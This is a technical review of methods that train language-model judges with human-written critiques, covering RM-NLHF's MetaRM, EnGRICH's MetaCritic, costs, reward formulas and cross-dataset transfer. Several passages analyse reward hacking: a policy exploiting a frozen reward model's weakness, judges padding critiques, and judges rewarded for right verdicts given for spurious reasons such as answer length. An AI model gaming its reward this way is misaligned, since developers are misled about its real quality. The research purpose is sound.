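In the parallel version, the scoring model reads finished critiques while the judge is still writing others. This cuts the extra time per step from 85% to 26% for the smaller judge and from 33% to 17% for the larger one.

Comparing critiques is only part of that extra time, because RM-NLHF also runs and updates MetaRM, which predicts the critique reward for pairs without human critiques. Based on the timings of the separate stages, comparison accounts for 20 of the 40 extra seconds with the 7B judge, but only 5 of the 111 with the 32B judge. MetaRM is the same size as the judge, so it takes longer when the judge is larger. The outside scoring model takes about 113 seconds per step to compare critiques with either judge, and with the larger one, almost all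 of this happens while the judge is still writing. If every pair had a human critique, MetaRM would be unnecessary, but the scoring model would have several times as many critiques to read.

The main training run had 1,200 steps on 32 A100 graphics processors. Run in parallel, the 7B judge adds about 13 hours and the 32B judge about 37 hours, or roughly 430 and 1,180 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that is about $850 and $2,400.

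The scoring model adds a separate fee. Each step covers 256 pairs with eight outputs each, so the full run produces about 2.5 million outputs. If 22% of them belong to pairs with human critiques, the scoring model makes about 540,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues list gpt-5-mini at $2 per million tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per comparison, the fee would be about $1,100. Gemini-2.5-pro, at $15 per million tokens, would cost about $8,100 and make somewhat fewer mistakes. A developer could reduce the fee by skipping outputs with wrong verdicts, since their critiques receive no reward.

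The method in the rationale-consistency study should cost less per comparison, because it reuses fixed checklists and a small open model does the matching.

All of these sums are small compared with the cost of training a judge. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on all of HelpSteer3-Preference in 30 node-hours (each node has eight H100 processors). Their judge took 3,264 node-hours on the same data, 109 times as much, and its training did not include a reward for its critiques.

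### A budget for 12,000 pairs

A developer who pays for critiques could use the same annotator hours to collect more preference labels. Without published times, estimating how many labels could be collected in the time one critique takes requires assumptions, which the average lengths in HelpSteer3-Preference can inform. A conversation has about 2,640 characters and each of the two answers about 1,700, or roughly 1,000 words in total, which takes about four minutes to read at 240 words per minute. Judging a pair should therefore take at least five minutes, and perhaps ten or twenty if the annotator has to check facts or follow code.

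Suppose annotators compose text at 20 words per minute. A short comparison of about 36 words then takes two minutes, and the short comparison plus two long comments (about 180 words) takes nine. Suppose also that three people annotate each pair, whether or not they write reasons. The number of additional pairs that the same hours would label is

extra labeled pairs = 12,000 × (extra minutes per critique) / (minutes to judge a pair)

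Annotators who write critiques while labeling spend extra time only on the writing, but if they add critiques later, they also have to judge the pair again.

| What annotators write for 12,000 pairs | Extra labels if judging takes 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comparison, with the label | 4,800 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Short comparison and long comments, with the label | 21,600 | 10,800 | 5,400 |
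| Short comparison, added later | 16,800 | 14,400 | 13,200 |

Writing the short comparisons at the same time as the labels would take 1,200 hours, or $36,000 at an assumed $30 per hour. Adding the long comments would raise the total to 5,400 hours and $162,000. Adding short comparisons later, with ten minutes to judge each pair, would take 7,200 hours and $216,000. These figures exclude vendors' fees and recruitment. Even the cheapest option costs several times as much as the extra computing for a training run, but the developer can reuse the critiques in every later run.

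Asking annotators to write critiques along with labels is more worthwhile when a pair is harder to judge. If a difficult code problem takes twenty minutes to judge, two minutes of writing adds only 10% to the time, and the critique records some of what the annotator learned. For an easy pair, the writing takes up a larger share of the time and there is less to explain.

Neither the RM-NLHF paper nor the rationale-consistency study compares critiques with the extra labels that the same money would buy. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B performed about as well with 12,000 critiqued pairs as with 60,000 labeled ones, but this is only weak evidence that critiques are worth their cost. If the critiques made up for the 48,000 missing labels, they would be worth buying under every assumption in the table, where the same hours produce at most 21,600 labels. However, the similar results may only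 mean that the extra labels added little.

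## How can a few critiques supervise pairs that have none?

Most preference pairs have a label but no human critique. The simplest way to train on a mixed dataset is to reward good critiques on the critiqued pairs and use the plain outcome reward on the rest. In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues tested this in short runs of 150 steps, hiding the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3's training pairs. The resulting judges were less accurate than judges trained with the outcome reward on all the pairs.

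They call this result "catastrophic", which is too strong, since the two judges still beat their untrained starting models by 1.3 and 4.1 points on average over seven benchmarks. They argue that the rewards conflict, because a flawed critique with a right verdict earns less than a sound one on the critiqued half but the same on the other half. It isn't obvious why this would be worse than having no critique reward at all, and Li and colleagues did not see the same effect in EnGRICH, where judges with critique rewards on the critiqued set alone scored about as well as outcome-only judges, or better.

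RM-NLHF and EnGRICH both got better results by training a helper model on the critiqued pairs and using it to grade the judge's critiques on the pairs that have only labels. RM-NLHF's helper, MetaRM, gives each critique a score. EnGRICH's helper, MetaCritic, lists the points a critique should make and checks for them one by one. Neither helper is needed once the judge is trained.

### Predicting the score

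MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge's own starting model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Before the judge's training begins, the judge writes eight critiques for each critiqued pair, and the scorer compares them with the human critique. MetaRM then reads the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique, but not the human critique or the label, and learns to predict the reward:

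loss = average of (predicted reward − actual reward)²

In the main run this gave MetaRM about 290,000 scored critiques to learn from.

The actual reward here is the full RM-NLHF reward (with λ = 0.5, it is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and 1.5 if the critique is also sound). On a label-only pair, the label still determines whether the verdict is right, and MetaRM only sets the bonus:

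reward for a right verdict = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

A right verdict with a prediction of 1.3 therefore earns 1.3, and one with a prediction of 0.8 earns 1.

Because MetaRM predicts the verdict and the quality of the critique as one number, a critique with the right verdict on a hard pair can get no bonus even when it is probably sound. Suppose that, among critiques like the one MetaRM is scoring, 30% had a wrong verdict, 20% had a right verdict but were flawed, and 50% had a right verdict and were sound. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward, 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.95. This is below the reward of 1 for a right verdict alone, so the bonus is zero. But the label shows that the verdict was right, and five in seven critiques with right verdicts were sound, which would justify a bonus of 5/7 × 0.5 = 0.36. MetaRM could give that bonus if it were given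 the label, but none of the variants that Wang and colleagues tested provides it.

On easy pairs, GRPO can magnify small errors in MetaRM's predictions, just as it cancels a small λ. If all eight verdicts are right and MetaRM predicts 1.31 for four critiques and 1.30 for the other four, the advantages are still +1 and −1. The judge therefore gets the same update as if a human critique had clearly supported the first four and contradicted the others.

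### Why MetaRM has to keep learning

MetaRM first learns from critiques that the untrained judge wrote, but training changes how the judge writes. For example, the judge trained with RM-NLHF came to use words such as "unusable" and "critical" much more often. If those words mostly appeared in sound critiques at the start, MetaRM may have learned to reward them, which would make its scores less reliable once the judge uses them everywhere.

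Wang and colleagues checked for this drift by comparing MetaRM's scores on HelpSteer3 validation pairs with scores based on the human critiques. A MetaRM that kept learning stayed accurate, while a frozen one started out about as accurate but got steadily worse as the judge trained.

Each training step updates both models in this order:

1. The judge writes eight outputs for every pair in the batch.
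2. The scorer compares the critiques of critiqued pairs with the human ones, which gives those outputs their rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on these newly scored critiques.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts the bonuses for the label-only pairs.
5. GRPO updates the judge with the rewards from both sets.

So when MetaRM grades the label-only pairs, it has just trained on critiques from the current version of the judge. If a batch of 256 pairs has the same mix as the full dataset, about 57 of them have human critiques, which gives MetaRM about 450 new examples per step.

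Other research has found the same kind of drift in models that score answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and the answers the policy writes later. Retraining the reward model at intervals, rather than after every update, was enough to clearly improve results in summarization and chat.

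Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) show in *Cooper* how much damage drift can do. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, using a reward model that was 89% accurate on a standard test. When they kept the reward model frozen, the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum, but the policy's average score on five benchmarks fell from 54.9% before training to 38.9%. When they updated the reward model throughout training, the policy's score rose to 58.0%. The updated reward model's accuracy on the standard test stayed near 89.7%, so that test gave little sign of the weakness the policy had exploited in the frozen one.

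A frozen MetaRM should do less harm than the frozen reward model in *Cooper*, because MetaRM can only add a bonus to right verdicts, whereas *Cooper*'s model supplied the whole reward. But MetaRM's updates rest on weaker evidence. *Cooper* updated its reward model with answers that a rule-based checker had marked correct, and such marks were right 96% of the time. The scorer that trains MetaRM misjudged about one critique in seven in a small test.

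### What the MetaRM variants show

Wang and colleagues compared several versions of MetaRM that all used human critiques on the critiqued set and differed only in the reward for label-only pairs. The averages below are percentages across seven benchmarks.

| Reward on the label-only set | Qwen-7B judge | Llama-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Label and frozen MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
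| Label and updated MetaRM (the standard method) | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| The same, with faster updates | 54.1 | not tested |
| The same, with predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 54.7 | not tested |
| The same, with a classifier instead of regression | 54.0 | not tested |
| Updated MetaRM without the label | 55.8 | 61.4 |

Updating MetaRM added only 0.6 points with one judge and 0.8 with the other. Most of each gain came from one benchmark, SCAN-HPD for the Qwen judge and RewardBench 2 for the Llama judge, and without it the gain is about 0.2 points for both. The drift in MetaRM's accuracy looks real, but it had little effect on the judges' verdicts in these runs. Longer runs would give the drift more time to affect them.

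When Wang and colleagues updated MetaRM faster, by doubling its learning rate and training it twice on each batch, the judge scored lower than the one with a frozen MetaRM. They think the rapid changes made training unstable. Updating MetaRM before using it may not matter much. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which inspired the design, used a reward model that scores each token of a solution in mathematics or programming. Updating that model before scoring made it more accurate but hardly changed the policy's training reward.

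Without the preference label, MetaRM's prediction is the entire reward, so the judge learns nothing directly from the human preferences on those pairs. The Qwen judge did slightly better this way than with the standard method, but the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. With only one run of each, it's hard to say why the judges differed, but keeping the label is safer.

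When HelpSteer3 was split in half, the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. This is encouraging, but both halves came from the same annotators and kinds of prompt. MetaRM's updates also use only critiqued pairs, so they can correct for changes in the judge's writing but not for differences between HelpSteer3 and other datasets.

### Listing what a critique should say

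MetaCritic has two parts, a list-writer and a checker, which Li and colleagues call the rubric generator and the critique verifier. Each is a small set of weights added to a frozen copy of the judge's starting model.

The list-writer reads the prompt and the two answers and writes one to five points that a sound critique should make. Each point must be a specific, checkable claim about one of the answers, and the list must not name an overall winner. The list-writer doesn't see the label, any human critique or the judge's critique.

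The checker compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. One example point in its instructions is that Response B gives 3009.6 for 50 × 4.18 × 12, when the correct answer is 2508.

| What the judge's critique says | Mark |
|---|---|
| Response B gets the product wrong, and it should be 2508. | Matched |
| Response B is less detailed. | Missing |
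| Response B calculates the result correctly. | Incorrect |

A critique that makes only part of a point, without contradicting it, also counts as missing it.

The marks give a score called Keypoint-F1. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, then

precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For example, the annotators made four points about the pair of advertisements for Tips. Suppose a judge correctly identifies that the losing answer leaves out the product's name and that the winning answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance. It doesn't mention the hashtags, and it wrongly states that the losing answer keeps to the limit. Then m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, and Keypoint-F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge hadn't mentioned the limit, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, because a false claim about a listed point lowers the score more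 than leaving the point out. If it had correctly stated that the answer ran over the limit, the score would be 6/7, or 0.86.

Keypoint-F1 ignores claims about anything outside the list, even false ones, whereas RM-NLHF's F1 penalizes extra key arguments, even valid ones. A judge therefore isn't penalized under Keypoint-F1 for giving a good reason the list-writer missed, but it can also pad its critiques to try to match more points. Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of other judges, so padding doesn't seem to have become a serious problem.

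As in RM-NLHF, a critique adds to the reward only when its verdict is right. The reward is then 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1, with λ = 0.5, so the critique that scored 0.57 would receive 1.29.

### Teaching the list-writer

Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model, first turns each human critique in the critiqued set into a reference list. The list-writer learns to produce that list from the prompt and the two answers alone, then writes its own lists for the same pairs. Qwen3.7-Max marks some of the untrained judge's critiques against these lists, and the checker learns to reproduce the marks.

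After that, the checker stays fixed, but the list-writer keeps learning while the judge trains. For each label-only pair, the judge writes eight outputs and the list-writer writes four lists. The checker scores all eight critiques against every list. A list earns a higher reward if critiques with right verdicts score above critiques with wrong ones:

reward for a list = average of ln σ(score with right verdict − score with wrong verdict)

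The average covers every combination of a right output and a wrong one, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. Here are three possible lists, with one right output and one wrong output:

| List | Critique with right verdict | Critique with wrong verdict | Reward for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a fault that only the first critique found | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.44 |
| Fits both critiques equally well | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
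| Favors the losing answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.04 |

GRPO then makes lists like the first more likely.

The list-writer can learn from a label-only pair only if the judge's eight verdicts on it include both right and wrong ones. For a separate baseline, Li and colleagues sampled eight outputs per training pair from the untrained judges and kept the pairs with both a right and a wrong verdict. About 41% of pairs qualified for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Gemma3-12B, so the list-writer probably learns nothing from most label-only pairs.

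The method can also bring back the problem critiques were supposed to solve, because on label-only pairs the list-writer learns which points go with right verdicts, and these may not be the points that justify them. Suppose the judge often picks the right answer because it is longer, and gives that as its reason. A list that includes "Response A is more detailed" will then rank the right outputs above the wrong ones and earn a good reward, even if length had nothing to do with the human preference.

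Continuing to train the list-writer on the critiqued pairs provides some protection. For those pairs, the reference list also ranks critiques that reach the same verdict, so the list-writer gets a higher reward for distinguishing critiques with sound reasons from those that are right by luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee agreement with human judgement on unfamiliar data.

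### A second try when every verdict is wrong

When all eight verdicts are wrong, every reward is zero, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. MetaRM can't help because it adds a bonus only to correct verdicts. EnGRICH uses MetaCritic's marks to give the judge another try.

The training program picks one of the eight outputs at random and shows the judge the critique from that output, along with the list and the mark for each point. The judge then writes a new critique and verdict. The instructions tell it to check the listed points against the answers, since the points may be mistaken. They don't include the label or say that the first verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is right, the new output replaces the old one in the group. Otherwise, the group stays the same and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

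If a retry succeeds with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.57, it gets a reward of 1.29, and the group's mean reward becomes 0.16. EnGRICH doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the retry gets an advantage of +1.13 and each of the seven failures gets −0.16.

Training scales down the retry's advantage because the judge wrote the retry with help that it won't have later. A formula sets the scaling factor from the probability that the judge would write the same text from the ordinary prompt. With the published settings, the factor is about one-twelfth, which reduces the retry's advantage from 1.13 to 0.09. Each failure's negative advantage is larger in magnitude than that, so the judge seems to learn more from its failures than from the corrected critique.

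A successful retry may also be weak evidence that the judge's reasoning improved. Retries happen only after eight wrong verdicts, and there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that switched its verdict on every retry would always be right. Withholding the label reduces this risk, but a request to reconsider still hints that the earlier verdicts were wrong. The program also accepts a retry based on its format and verdict alone, so the new critique need not be better than the old one.

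The retries seem to help, since removing them lowered EnGRICH's scores on most benchmarks. But Li and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't show that a guided retry works better than one more ordinary attempt. To find out, they would need to give another judge the same number of extra attempts without the list.

### One number or named points

The two helpers keep different parts of a human critique. In the earlier example about the French Revolution, the human critic preferred Response A because Response B got the history wrong. MetaRM can learn from this that a critique praising only A's structure deserves a low score, but it passes on only that score. MetaCritic's list could include the point that Response B blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge could then use that point to correct its critique in a retry, and a developer could read it when a reward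 looks odd.

Naming the points also makes MetaCritic's task harder than MetaRM's. MetaRM only has to recognize a good critique, while MetaCritic has to find the decisive faults itself, using a model no larger than the judge. It may get them wrong on an unfamiliar kind of problem. If MetaCritic lists a wrong calculation as right, a judge that catches the error is marked incorrect. MetaRM can also score that judge too low, perhaps because the critique doesn't resemble the ones it learned from, but nobody can tell from the score what went wrong.

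Li and colleagues tested the lists on 100 questions from HelpSteer3 and 100 from RM-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked every point, and a list passed only if all its points were correct. More lists passed when the list-writer had learned from more human critiques, and training it alongside the judge improved the lists further. But the test doesn't count omissions, so a list with one correct but trivial point would pass.

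The checker is subject to the same drift that made a frozen MetaRM less accurate, because it learned from the untrained judge's critiques and is never updated. Li and colleagues found it consistently accurate, and more human critiques improved it only slightly. They suggest that the starting model might be able to check critiques without extra training. Deciding whether a text makes a given point is ordinary reading comprehension, so the checker may well stay accurate when the judge's style changes. But the test used critiques from a separate judge trained with the outcome reward, so it didn't show whether the checker stays accurate on critiques from a judge trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy it.

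## How far do critiques from one dataset help on others?

A developer who wants to train on human critiques will usually have to use critiques collected by someone else. RM-NLHF, EnGRICH and the rationale-consistency study all took their training critiques from HelpSteer3, whose prompts come from chatbot conversations and whose annotators followed one set of guidelines. The developer's own preference pairs may be about safety, fiction or mathematics, and the people who labeled them may value different qualities in a response. The evidence that HelpSteer3's critiques help is weaker for data that differs more from HelpSteer3.

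### From one half of HelpSteer3 to the other

In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues trained judges with critiques for only half of HelpSteer3, using MetaRM, a model that predicts critique scores, for the rest. These judges performed nearly as well as those trained with critiques for every pair. The researchers warn that this "may not hold for out-of-distribution settings", meaning data unlike HelpSteer3.

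These judges were trained only on HelpSteer3, so their accuracy on six other benchmarks is also evidence about transfer. The comparison judges received only the outcome reward on the half of the data without critiques. Judges trained with an updated MetaRM scored 1.9 points higher on average across the six benchmarks, whether they started from Qwen or Llama. The gains varied by benchmark, with the Qwen judge gaining 4.7 points on SCAN-HPD but nothing on RewardBench 2, and the Llama judge gaining 4.6 points on HREF but only 0.3 on SCAN-HPD. Both gained more than 3 points on LitBench, which tests creative writing.

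The comparison judges were a weak baseline, though, because their mixture of rewards did worse than the outcome reward alone, so the gain over plain labels is probably smaller than 1.9 points.

### Adding datasets that have only labels

RM-NLHF's main experiment is closer to what a developer would do. Wang and colleagues combined 36,255 HelpSteer3 pairs that had critiques with 127,807 pairs from 12 other collections, from which they used only the labels.

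| Kind of data | Pairs | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, with critiques | 36,255 | HelpSteer3 |
| General chat | 46,104 | Magpie-Pro, Llama 3.1 version |
| Mathematics | 27,713 | A mathematics preference mixture |
| Safety | 16,080 | A safety subset of HH-RLHF |
| Instruction following | 12,000 | Tulu 3 |
| Creative writing | 12,000 | LitBench |
| Code | 8,000 | Code-Preference-Pairs |
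| Knowledge | 5,910 | WebInstruct |

They trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on this mixture with the full method and another with the outcome reward alone. In a third run, MetaRM also learned from the label-only pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Content and source of its labels | Outcome reward | RM-NLHF | MetaRM also trained on label-only pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
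| HelpSteer3 | Chat, STEM, code, languages; annotators | 71.25 | 73.81 | 72.91 |
| RewardBench 2 | Facts, instructions, mathematics, safety; mixed sources | 54.40 | 57.57 | 56.84 |
| SCAN-HPD | Writing, role-play, knowledge, code, mathematics; majority vote | 67.09 | 68.22 | 71.09 |
| HREF | Instruction following; majority vote | 66.50 | 69.26 | 68.57 |
| LitBench | Stories from Reddit; upvotes | 65.40 | 65.83 | 65.69 |
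| WQ-LMArena | General writing; one person per pair | 53.14 | 54.16 | 53.63 |
| WPB | Fiction, poetry, scripts, documents; people working with AI | 53.25 | 55.21 | 54.56 |
| Average | | 61.58 | 63.44 | 63.33 |

The paper's printed average for RM-NLHF is too high, as noted earlier, but its other two averages are correct. The gain from critiques is therefore 1.9 points, not the 3.2 given by the printed averages.

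Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks. The gain was 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and averaged 1.7 points on the other six, so most of the benefit seems to have transferred. The smallest gain was 0.4 points, on LitBench.

The critiques explain less than half of this judge's lead over rival judges built from the same starting model. RRM-7B, a rival that also learned from outcomes, averages 58.95%. The outcome-only judge in the table beats it by 2.6 points, presumably because of that judge's training data and settings, and the critiques add another 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for an outcome-only judge with 32 billion parameters, so readers can't tell how much the critiques contribute to their largest judge's 2.6-point lead over the best rival of its size.

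The experiment also doesn't show how the critiques helped on other benchmarks, because the outcome-only run removed the rewards based on human critiques and the rewards from MetaRM together. Judges may have learned better ways of evaluating responses from the HelpSteer3 pairs and used them on all the data, in which case MetaRM's scores on the other collections would have contributed little.

### Did MetaRM need to adapt?

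The last column of the table comes from a test of whether MetaRM should also train on the other collections. Since those pairs have no human critiques, Wang and colleagues derived targets from the labels. A critique with a wrong verdict got a target of 0, and one with a right verdict got 1 + λ/2, which is 1.25 if λ is 0.5. The judge did better when MetaRM trained on HelpSteer3 alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that HelpSteer3 has "sufficient transferability" for training MetaRM.

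With the corrected average, the difference is only 0.1 points. HelpSteer3 alone scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher on six benchmarks and 2.9 points lower on SCAN-HPD, a difference of 18 of that benchmark's 626 pairs. A second pair of training runs could easily reverse the overall result.

The made-up targets also make this a poor test of adaptation. They give the same value to every critique with a right verdict, sound or flawed, so they contain no information about the quality of those critiques on the new data, and training on them in effect pushes MetaRM to stop distinguishing sound critiques from flawed ones. If all eight verdicts on a mathematics pair are right and MetaRM predicts 1.25 for each critique, every advantage is zero, as with the outcome reward.

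If MetaRM learned these targets well, the judge received critique-based rewards on HelpSteer3 and little more than labels elsewhere, yet it still averaged 63.33%. Nearly all of the 1.9-point gain would then have come from the critiqued pairs rather than from MetaRM's scores on other data. The paper doesn't report how closely MetaRM fitted the targets, so this explanation is uncertain, but it is at least as consistent with the result as the researchers' conclusion is.

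A more direct check would compare MetaRM's scores with human critiques from another dataset. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only on HelpSteer3's validation pairs. HelpSteer2, one of their label-only collections, would have been convenient for this check because NVIDIA's annotators later wrote reasons for preferences between its answers.

### EnGRICH on a similar mixture

Li and colleagues built a smaller mixture in the same way, with 12,000 critiqued pairs from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 label-only pairs. They trained separate judges with the outcome reward, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH. EnGRICH uses a helper, MetaCritic, that lists the points a critique should make and checks for them. They tested the judges on the same benchmarks as above, except that RM-Bench replaced WPB.

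With Qwen3-4B, the outcome reward averaged 65.93%, RM-NLHF 66.25% and EnGRICH 69.22%. With Gemma3-12B, the averages were, in the same order, 67.44%, 67.21% and 70.32%. The next table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with the outcome reward.

| Benchmark | RM-NLHF, Qwen | EnGRICH, Qwen | RM-NLHF, Gemma | EnGRICH, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | −0.2 | +1.9 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
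| RewardBench 2 | −0.8 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +4.2 |
| RM-Bench | +0.2 | +1.3 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| SCAN-HPD | +0.6 | +2.9 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| HREF | +1.0 | +6.4 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| LitBench | +0.5 | +2.4 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
| WQ-LMArena | +0.9 | +5.1 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Average | +0.3 | +3.3 | −0.2 | +2.9 |

RM-NLHF reports a 1.9-point gain, but in the re-run the gain was almost zero, both on HelpSteer3 and on other benchmarks. The re-run used fewer pairs and gave critiques less weight in each update.

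EnGRICH improved on every benchmark, but its gain on HelpSteer3 was among the smallest. This is surprising if the gain comes from HelpSteer3's critiques, which should help most on pairs from the same annotators. The judges trained with outcomes alone may have had less left to learn on HelpSteer3, since it supplied a fifth of their training pairs. Besides rewarding good critiques, EnGRICH gives the judge a second try when all eight verdicts are wrong and keeps training its list-writer on the labels of the other collections.

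### What carries over, and what has to be learned again

Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. Two of these runs help to separate what the critiques taught from what the other collections' labels taught:

- In one run, the judge got MetaCritic's help only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs and learned from labels alone on the other 48,000.
- In the other run, the list-writer learned from the critiques beforehand and then stayed frozen while it supervised the judge on all 60,000 pairs.

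With Gemma3-12B, the judge with help only on critiqued pairs averages 67.4% over the seven benchmarks, the same as with labels alone, while the judge with the frozen list-writer averages 66.7%. With Qwen3-4B, the two judges average 67.2% and 66.2%, both above the 65.9% from labels alone.

These averages hide a difference between HelpSteer3 and everything else. The table below separates HelpSteer3 from the average of the other six benchmarks.

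| Training | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, other six | Gemma, HelpSteer3 | Gemma, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 75.2 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| EnGRICH, help on critiqued pairs only | 76.9 | 65.6 | 77.2 | 65.7 |
| EnGRICH, frozen list-writer | 77.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| EnGRICH, complete | 77.1 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

With a frozen list-writer, the judges kept most or all of EnGRICH's gain on HelpSteer3. On the other six benchmarks, the Qwen judge lost the gain, and the Gemma judge scored a point lower than with labels alone. A list-writer trained only on HelpSteer3's critiques seems to write useful lists for HelpSteer3 and unhelpful ones elsewhere. For a pair of safety answers, for example, it might list clarity and missing detail when the choice depends on whether the model should have refused.

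Most of the gain on other benchmarks therefore depends on the list-writer's continued training, which used the other collections' labels to teach it which points go with correct verdicts. In this experiment, the critiques did not transfer without that training.

Freezing the list-writer also ended its training on the human reference lists for HelpSteer3, which could have made its lists worse in general. But accuracy on HelpSteer3 hardly dropped, so this is unlikely to explain why the losses were mainly on the other benchmarks. Each setup was also run only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

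Supervision on the other collections also made flawed critiques less common among the judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, an improvement that accuracy doesn't measure. When MetaCritic supervised the judge only on critiqued pairs, 32.7% of these verdicts had flawed critiques with Qwen and 22.1% with Gemma. With supervision on all pairs, the shares fell to 28.1% and 17.1%. Training on mathematics, safety and fiction seems to have brought the judge's reasons on HelpSteer3 closer to the annotators', although some of the improvement may come from having five times as many pairs with a reward for critiques.

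### How many critiques are enough?

If the list-writer must learn from new labels anyway, does it need human critiques at all? The experiment described earlier, in which Li and colleagues gave MetaCritic 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques, helps answer this. With 0 critiques, both parts of MetaCritic started as the untrained model, but in all four cases the list-writer kept learning as the judge trained.

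For both starting models, the average over the seven benchmarks rose with each increase, reaching the 69.22% and 70.32% given above at 12,000. The average had already improved at 3,000, which is 5% of the pairs. Li and colleagues show the intermediate points only on a graph. Critiques appear to give the list-writer a better starting point for learning from labels, even on other datasets.

The curve does not level off, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop collecting critiques. It also includes the contribution of Qwen3.7-Max, the stronger model that turned the critiques into training examples.

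Li and colleagues also measured the quality of the lists on 100 questions each from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and chose RM-Bench to test transfer. However, they report the average of the two results, which could rise substantially even if a list-writer improved greatly on HelpSteer3 and only slightly on RM-Bench.

### Training on HelpSteer3 alone, testing elsewhere

Wang and colleagues' rationale-consistency study gives the clearest evidence that critiques can help on benchmarks from other sources. Their critique reward raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and by 6 to 9 points on JudgeBench. They trained only on HelpSteer3 and changed only the reward, so labels from other datasets can't explain the gains.

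Unlike HelpSteer3's labels, the labels in these benchmarks are based on correctness. The better answer in JudgeBench is the correct one, and the losing answers in RM-Bench contain deliberate errors. A judge can't do better on these benchmarks by learning what a particular group of annotators likes.

Some of the largest gains on JudgeBench were in areas where HelpSteer3 has no matching domain. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the 14B judge's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.9%, and the 30B judge's rose from 65.6% to 73.4%. In mathematics, the 14B judge improved from 78.6% to 91.1%, while the 30B judge stayed at 82.1%.

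The critiques may have helped on other datasets by teaching the judge to check responses. To match a human reason such as "Response A exceeds the limit", a judge has to count, and counting also helps with questions that no HelpSteer3 annotator saw. This would also explain why a judge's verdicts can improve on other datasets even if the annotators' particular concerns don't transfer. EnGRICH's frozen list-writer had a harder task because it had to name in advance the points that would decide each unfamiliar pair.

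Both benchmarks are older than the Qwen3 models, so the models' original training may have included some of the questions. RM-NLHF left both benchmarks out for this reason. Any such overlap can't easily explain the gap between two judges that share a starting model, but it may have raised both scores.

RM-NLHF's training data includes 12,000 pairs from LitBench's training set, and EnGRICH's includes 6,000. The test pairs are separate, but they come from the same website and have the same kind of label. A gain on LitBench in these studies therefore shows transfer from critiqued training data to training data that has only labels, rather than transfer to an unfamiliar dataset.

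The LitBench labels by themselves seem to have helped the judges very little. In Li and colleagues' experiments, outcome training that included them changed accuracy on LitBench from 62.8% to 63.3% with Qwen and from 67.0% to 66.7% with Gemma. RC-GRPO, the judge trained only on critiqued HelpSteer3 pairs, reached 63.5% with Qwen and 65.8% with Gemma. Overlap with the training data is therefore a poor explanation for high scores in general, though EnGRICH's list-writer may have benefited more from the LitBench pairs. EnGRICH also improved by 2.6 to 6.4 points on HREF and WQ-LMArena, neither of which supplied training pairs.

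### Other annotators

So far, transfer has meant more accurate verdicts on other datasets. It is harder to test whether the judge's reasons also match those of new people, because that requires a second set of human critiques. CW-Atomic, which has 207 creative-writing pairs and was built for the rationale-consistency study, is one such set.

Wang and colleagues ranked language models by how well their reasons matched human reasons on HelpSteer3, ranked them again on CW-Atomic, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

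ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between the two orderings of the models was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a list of 19 models, that would correspond to a typical shift of about three places. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose to first place on creative writing.

The similar order of models on the two sets suggests that the measure captures a general ability to find what people notice. This supports using HelpSteer3 to choose among existing models. But it doesn't show that training on HelpSteer3's critiques makes a judge agree with other people, since a strong model could do well on both sets without training on either.

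The training results are less encouraging. Training with critiques brought the judge's reasons much closer to human ones on HelpSteer3 but hardly changed them on CW-Atomic. Critique training looks better when compared with outcome-only training, which made the reasons worse on both datasets. The critique-trained judge led the outcome-only judge by 16.1 points on HelpSteer3 and by about half as much, 8.5 points, on CW-Atomic.

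CW-Atomic changes both the annotators and the kind of text, so either could have caused the loss. Creative writing might need different reasons even from the same annotators. Pairs already seen in training may also have raised the HelpSteer3 figure.

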